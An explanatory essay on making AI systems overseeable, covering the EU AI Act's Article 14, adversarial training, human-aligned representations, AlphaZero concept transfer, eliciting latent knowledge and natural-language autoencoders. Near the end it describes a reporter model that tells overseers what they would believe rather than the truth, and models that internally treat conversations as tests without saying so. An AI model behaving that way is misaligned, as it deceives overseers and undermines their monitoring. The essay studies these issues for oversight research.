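Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

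These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for those uses. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed obligations.

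Article 14 does not require overseers to perceive the features a model uses. A provider could plausibly explain a system's limitations with a good record of where it fails, even if nobody knows what it detects. The power to reverse an output is harder to use well. Suppose a network gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases, a doctor looking at the same heart traces is right in 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 42 cases out of 100, and a doctor who overrules the network each time will correct 6 errors and introduce 36. To do better, the doctor needs evidence the network did not have, such as the patient's breathlessness or an ultrasound scan.

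## Restricting models to human features or teaching people the models' concepts

When a doctor disagrees with a more accurate network, being able to overrule it helps little unless the doctor knows what its answer depends on. Developers can restrict the network to features the doctor also uses, which may reduce accuracy for every patient. Or they can teach the doctor some of the network's features, which takes experts' time and works only for features people can learn.

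### Adversarial training as a limit on features

Adversarial training restricts a network by making fragile features cost more than they contribute. Take again the input with 400 weak numbers, each with a mean of 0.1*y*, and a 401st number that equals *y* in 95% of cases. A linear classifier gives each number a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products. If an attacker can shift every number by up to *ε*, the attack can lower *y* times the sum by at most

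*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₄₀₁|).

With *ε* = 0.2, a positive weight *w* on one of the weak numbers adds an average of 0.1*w* to the score for the correct class but lets the attacker subtract up to 0.2*w*. Training against the attack therefore reduces all 400 of these weights to zero. The classifier keeps the 401st number because its mean is 0.9*y* and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.2. This classifier is somewhat less accurate than the unrestricted one on ordinary inputs but far more accurate under attack.

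Adversarial training selects features by how large they are relative to *ε*, the maximum perturbation size, which is only a rough proxy for what people can see. A network trained this way can easily keep using a count of white pixels that nobody would notice. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary and foggy pictures, and it can make a network rely more on backgrounds.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

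Developers can also train a network on people's judgements of which things are alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They started from an existing dataset in which people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. It covers 1,854 objects, with one picture of each.

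The researchers first adapted a large image network, the teacher, to these judgements. The network represents a picture as a list of numbers *x*, which they transformed into

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*.

They measured the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their transformed lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*, the teacher picks *k* as the odd one out with probability

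exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)].

For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose *W* and *b* to match estimated probabilities of the human choices, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling, which preserved the fine distinctions the network had already learned. On new triplets, the teacher chose the same picture as people 61.7% of the time. Random guessing would match 33.3% of the time, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%.

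They then used the teacher to produce far more judgements than people could supply. They grouped ImageNet photographs by their transformed representations, drew triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's outputs. Finally, they trained several other networks to reproduce these outputs while keeping each network's weights close to their original values. Nobody had judged these triplets, so the networks learned from a model's extrapolation of human judgements.

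To test the result, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. An individual participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. A model that always gives the most popular answer will match the majority more often than a typical person, who sometimes gives an unusual one, so the retrained networks' higher scores do not mean they had become more human than people.

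Before retraining, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. For triplets from broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This could make it easier for an overseer to question a network's answers, because the network would tend to be unsure in the same cases as people.

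The retrained networks also generalised better. When they learned new classes from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose in every test where the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of the same category, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A. This is better evidence that agreement with people helps than the correlation Sucholutsky and Griffiths found across 491 models, because here the researchers changed how closely the networks agreed with people and compared the same networks before and after.

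Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgements contain errors and vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. Their method also ignores context, although whether a bat belongs with a bird or a mouse depends on the purpose of the comparison. Nor can it help where people have no relevant judgements to give. For example, cardiologists who cannot see signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram cannot use heart weakness to pick the odd one out of three traces.

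### Human-like representations and human-like decisions

Similarity judgements constrain how close a network places a picture to others, but not which pixels it uses to do so. A network could recognise a lizard from an imperceptible texture, place it near other animals, and so match every human judgement in the training data. The gains on ImageNet-A don't rule this out, because those photographs contain no adversarial perturbations.

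Adversarial training has the opposite gap, since it limits which pixel changes can affect the answer but does not teach the network how people group things. Reznik and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks agreed with people on disputed pictures less often than people agreed with one another. A developer could combine the two methods, but a network could still get from human-like inputs to human-like groupings by steps nobody would recognise.

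It is therefore better to compare candidate models on cases where they give different answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with triplets on which one of their retrained networks disagreed with a baseline that had not learned from human judgements. Every participant agreed more often with the retrained network. This is good evidence about similarity judgements, but a hospital would have to repeat the test with the decisions it needs to make.

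### Extracting concepts from a chess program

Restricting a model to human features makes no sense when the model is valuable for what people don't know. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the detailed results.

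They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task, and represent it as a direction *v* in the activity of one layer of AlphaZero's network. To find such directions, they used the program's search. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the layer's activity after *t* moves of the continuation it prefers, and *z*⁻ₜ the activity after *t* moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

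*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

The concept is then at least as strongly present at every step of the better plan as in the worse one. Keeping the sum small favours directions that involve few neurons. The formula as written would also accept a *v* of all zeros, so a working version has to require some margin. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

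They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they searched only in positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. By the usual rating formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker (the 2023 version of the paper gives 68%).

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they took an older version of the network that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Training the older network on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

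The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the layer they used most, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the human positions themselves were slightly more varied. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions used, the main directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

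The novelty filter measures what is missing from a sample of human games, but players may know ideas that they rarely use. One concept the filter accepted involved attacking with a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move and then retreating, a trick chess players have long known. The way AlphaZero combined this trick with a queen sacrifice in its calculations did seem new to the researchers. The sacrifice brought no immediate attack, only better-placed pieces later.

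### What four grandmasters learned

Four of the world's best players took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and the future champion Dommaraju Gukesh. Each player first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. The study reports scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

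| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent of one another, an improvement this large would arise by chance only a few times in 100. But the second set may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle.

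A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster may have learned only that the answer in this kind of test tends to be a slow, surprising move. The researchers could have ruled this out by having half the participants study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. They had made this comparison with the older networks, but not with people. A control group would have been hard to assemble because so few elite players were available, though less famous players could have taken part.

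The players' comments are some evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, while the grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained why that pawn move would later help White's attack. The same player solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four. With another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle at the start but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a different puzzle at the end.

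Even if the improvement was genuine, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles, so they could not have used their own judgement to check most of its choices. The study also selected concepts that another network could learn from examples. That makes sense for teaching, but an overseer may be more worried about concepts that fail this test. The evidence that people can learn to use a feature is stronger for retinal photographs, where 57 people improved, but those features were much simpler.

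### A laboratory measure and two new words

People sometimes don't need to perceive a feature if they can name and measure it. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes a family of networks trained on human DNA, including the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. The company Prima Mente uses one of them to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. In 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, found that the network's predictions depended mostly on the lengths of the fragments.

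Goodfire then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, which reached an AUC of 0.78 in a pilot study. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in patients and healthy people, it could correctly identify about 71% of each group. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, it would flag about 71 patients and 264 healthy people. That would be a poor diagnostic test by itself, but it gives scientists a specific claim to investigate, that fragment lengths differ between patients and healthy people.

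Fragment length can mislead in the same way as the hospital traces in X-rays. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that handled patients' samples differently from healthy volunteers' samples could therefore produce a false signal. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the simple classifier also worked on an independent group of people, which makes it less likely that the signal came from how one set of samples was collected. Because the feature now has a name, other laboratories can test it on their own samples without the network.

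Many features won't correspond to an existing measurement or word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and therefore treat understanding a model as a communication problem. A useful new word should apply in many contexts but still convey something precise. A developer can add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it until the model responds to the word as intended.

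Hewitt and colleagues tested two such words. One controlled the length of a model's answers, and the other made repeated answers more varied. The tests show that a new word can give people control over a model's behaviour, but not that it can teach someone a concept they lack, because people already understand length and variety. Teaching would be harder to check, because two speakers can use a word alike in every case so far and still mean different things by it, as with "green" and "grue".

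### Do capable learners converge on the same concepts?

How much people can learn from models depends partly on whether the two arrive at similar concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters for what happens far away. A gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to know whether it will burst its container needs little more than its pressure. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines this claim with two others: that many different kinds of learner will discover roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

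Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a mathematical version. Suppose a thing consists of several parts, and a learner describes it with a summary Λ that has two properties. Once the learner knows Λ, no part gives any further information about the others. And the learner can work out Λ even if any one part is missing. A second learner with the same beliefs about the parts might use a different summary, Λ′, with the same two properties. With only two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, the second learner can work out Λ′ from either part alone, so

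Λ′ = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂).

Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so *f*(*X*₁) is independent of *g*(*X*₂). But these are the same quantity, which can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. The two learners' summaries contain the same information, so each learner could in principle translate the other's.

Non-robust features are evidence against the hypothesis. Networks of different designs learned similar non-robust features from the permuted training set, so they converged, but on features that people don't share. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both learners divide what they are modeling into the same parts and have the same beliefs about those parts. A network and a person don't meet that assumption, since the network receives differences of one brightness step, which people cannot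 detect.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it is about concepts, not the evidence a learner uses to recognise them. In the example with 401 numbers, one learner might look only at the last number and another only at the sum of the first 400, but both are estimating the same class. For the second learner, the class also comes very close to having the two properties, since the 400 numbers are independent given the class, and any 399 of them reveal it almost as well as all 400. So a network that uses an invisible texture may have the same concept of a cat as a person who uses the outline. This reply is convincing for ordinary photographs, but less so for pictures altered to fool the network. The network may label such a picture a deer when every person calls it a cat, and learners who share a concept should at least agree on cases this clear.

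Another reply is that image classifiers are too limited to be a fair test and that more capable systems will converge on human concepts. Chess gives this some support. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. But people and AlphaZero play by the same rules on the same 64 squares, so they start with the same parts, as the theorem requires.

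The evidence from vision is less favourable. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained for different tasks organised pictures quite differently until the researchers retrained them on the teacher's judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much larger multimodal models, agreed with people about as well as the better of the original image networks, or slightly better, but clearly less than the retrained ones. At least up to that point, greater capability had not made the models' similarity judgements fully match people's.

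Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same network size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. If that is right, it also weakens Gorton and Lewis's superposition explanation of adversarial examples. But Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis, and a neuron's strongest responses can be easy to interpret while its weak ones are not. Small perturbations may well work through the weak responses.

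Even if learners converge on the same concepts, those may not be the concepts a user wants. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital it came from. The hospital is therefore the kind of summary that a learner can recover with any part of the image missing, and capable learners are likely to discover it, even though it is a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia at other hospitals.

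### Translating a model's concepts into answers

An overseer usually wants answers to particular questions rather than a complete list of a model's concepts. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described why such answers are hard to get, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and fools the camera, so the picture still shows a diamond. The system's internal activity may contain the fact that the diamond is gone, because the system needed that fact to predict other events.

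Suppose a developer trains a second model, the reporter, to read this internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers for situations they understand. The developer wants a direct translator, which finds the relevant information and puts it into words. But training could produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe and gives that answer. If people are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers in training. They differ only when the camera fools people, and those are the cases where the overseer most needs the reporter.

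Mistakes in the training answers worsen the problem by favouring the human simulator over the direct translator. If people are wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, the translator disagrees with 100 of their answers and the simulator with none. Under the failure definition, the simulator uses a shortcut if the intended shift includes situations that deceive the overseers. Unlike an invisible texture, this shortcut depends on features people perceive.

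The problem would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, because a model that represents the diamond much as people do needs only a simple translation. A model that tracks the positions of billions of atoms might have nothing in it that corresponds to "the diamond". An independent ground truth would also help. An ultrasound scan can show whether a patient's heart is weak, but nobody has a comparable test for a report about what a network detected in the electrocardiogram.

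### Turning internal activity into text

The most direct attempts at translation so far concern language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a few paragraphs of text. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. If *h* is the original list and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

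‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between them. After training, the text preserved enough to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers. The rest might be noise, or it might include concepts for which there are no words.

Unlike the reporter, this does not need anyone to supply correct answers, so human mistakes cannot favour a simulator in the same way. But the objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the passages the model was processing. This step alone let the copies recover 30% to 40% of the variation. A description of what the model has read can therefore account for a good part of the score without revealing anything about what the model does with it.

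Researchers have nevertheless used the method to find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The generated texts suggested that the model had represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led the researchers to training examples with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

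They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the text to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. In about half the attempts, the model then used a rhyme that fitted the edited text. Buckner asked for this kind of intervention, though on the world rather than on the model.

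Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the texts can contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text might include a king who isn't in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The researchers also use the method to look for signs that a model internally treats a conversation as a test without saying so. They cannot check this directly, but the signs were more common in tests than in real use and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

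Such tools matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update, published in December 2026, also says that over the previous year the company's interpretability team moved from trying to explain networks completely to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity. Generated texts could be used for this monitoring, but they can contain invented details, so an overseer would have to confirm what they suggest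 by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.
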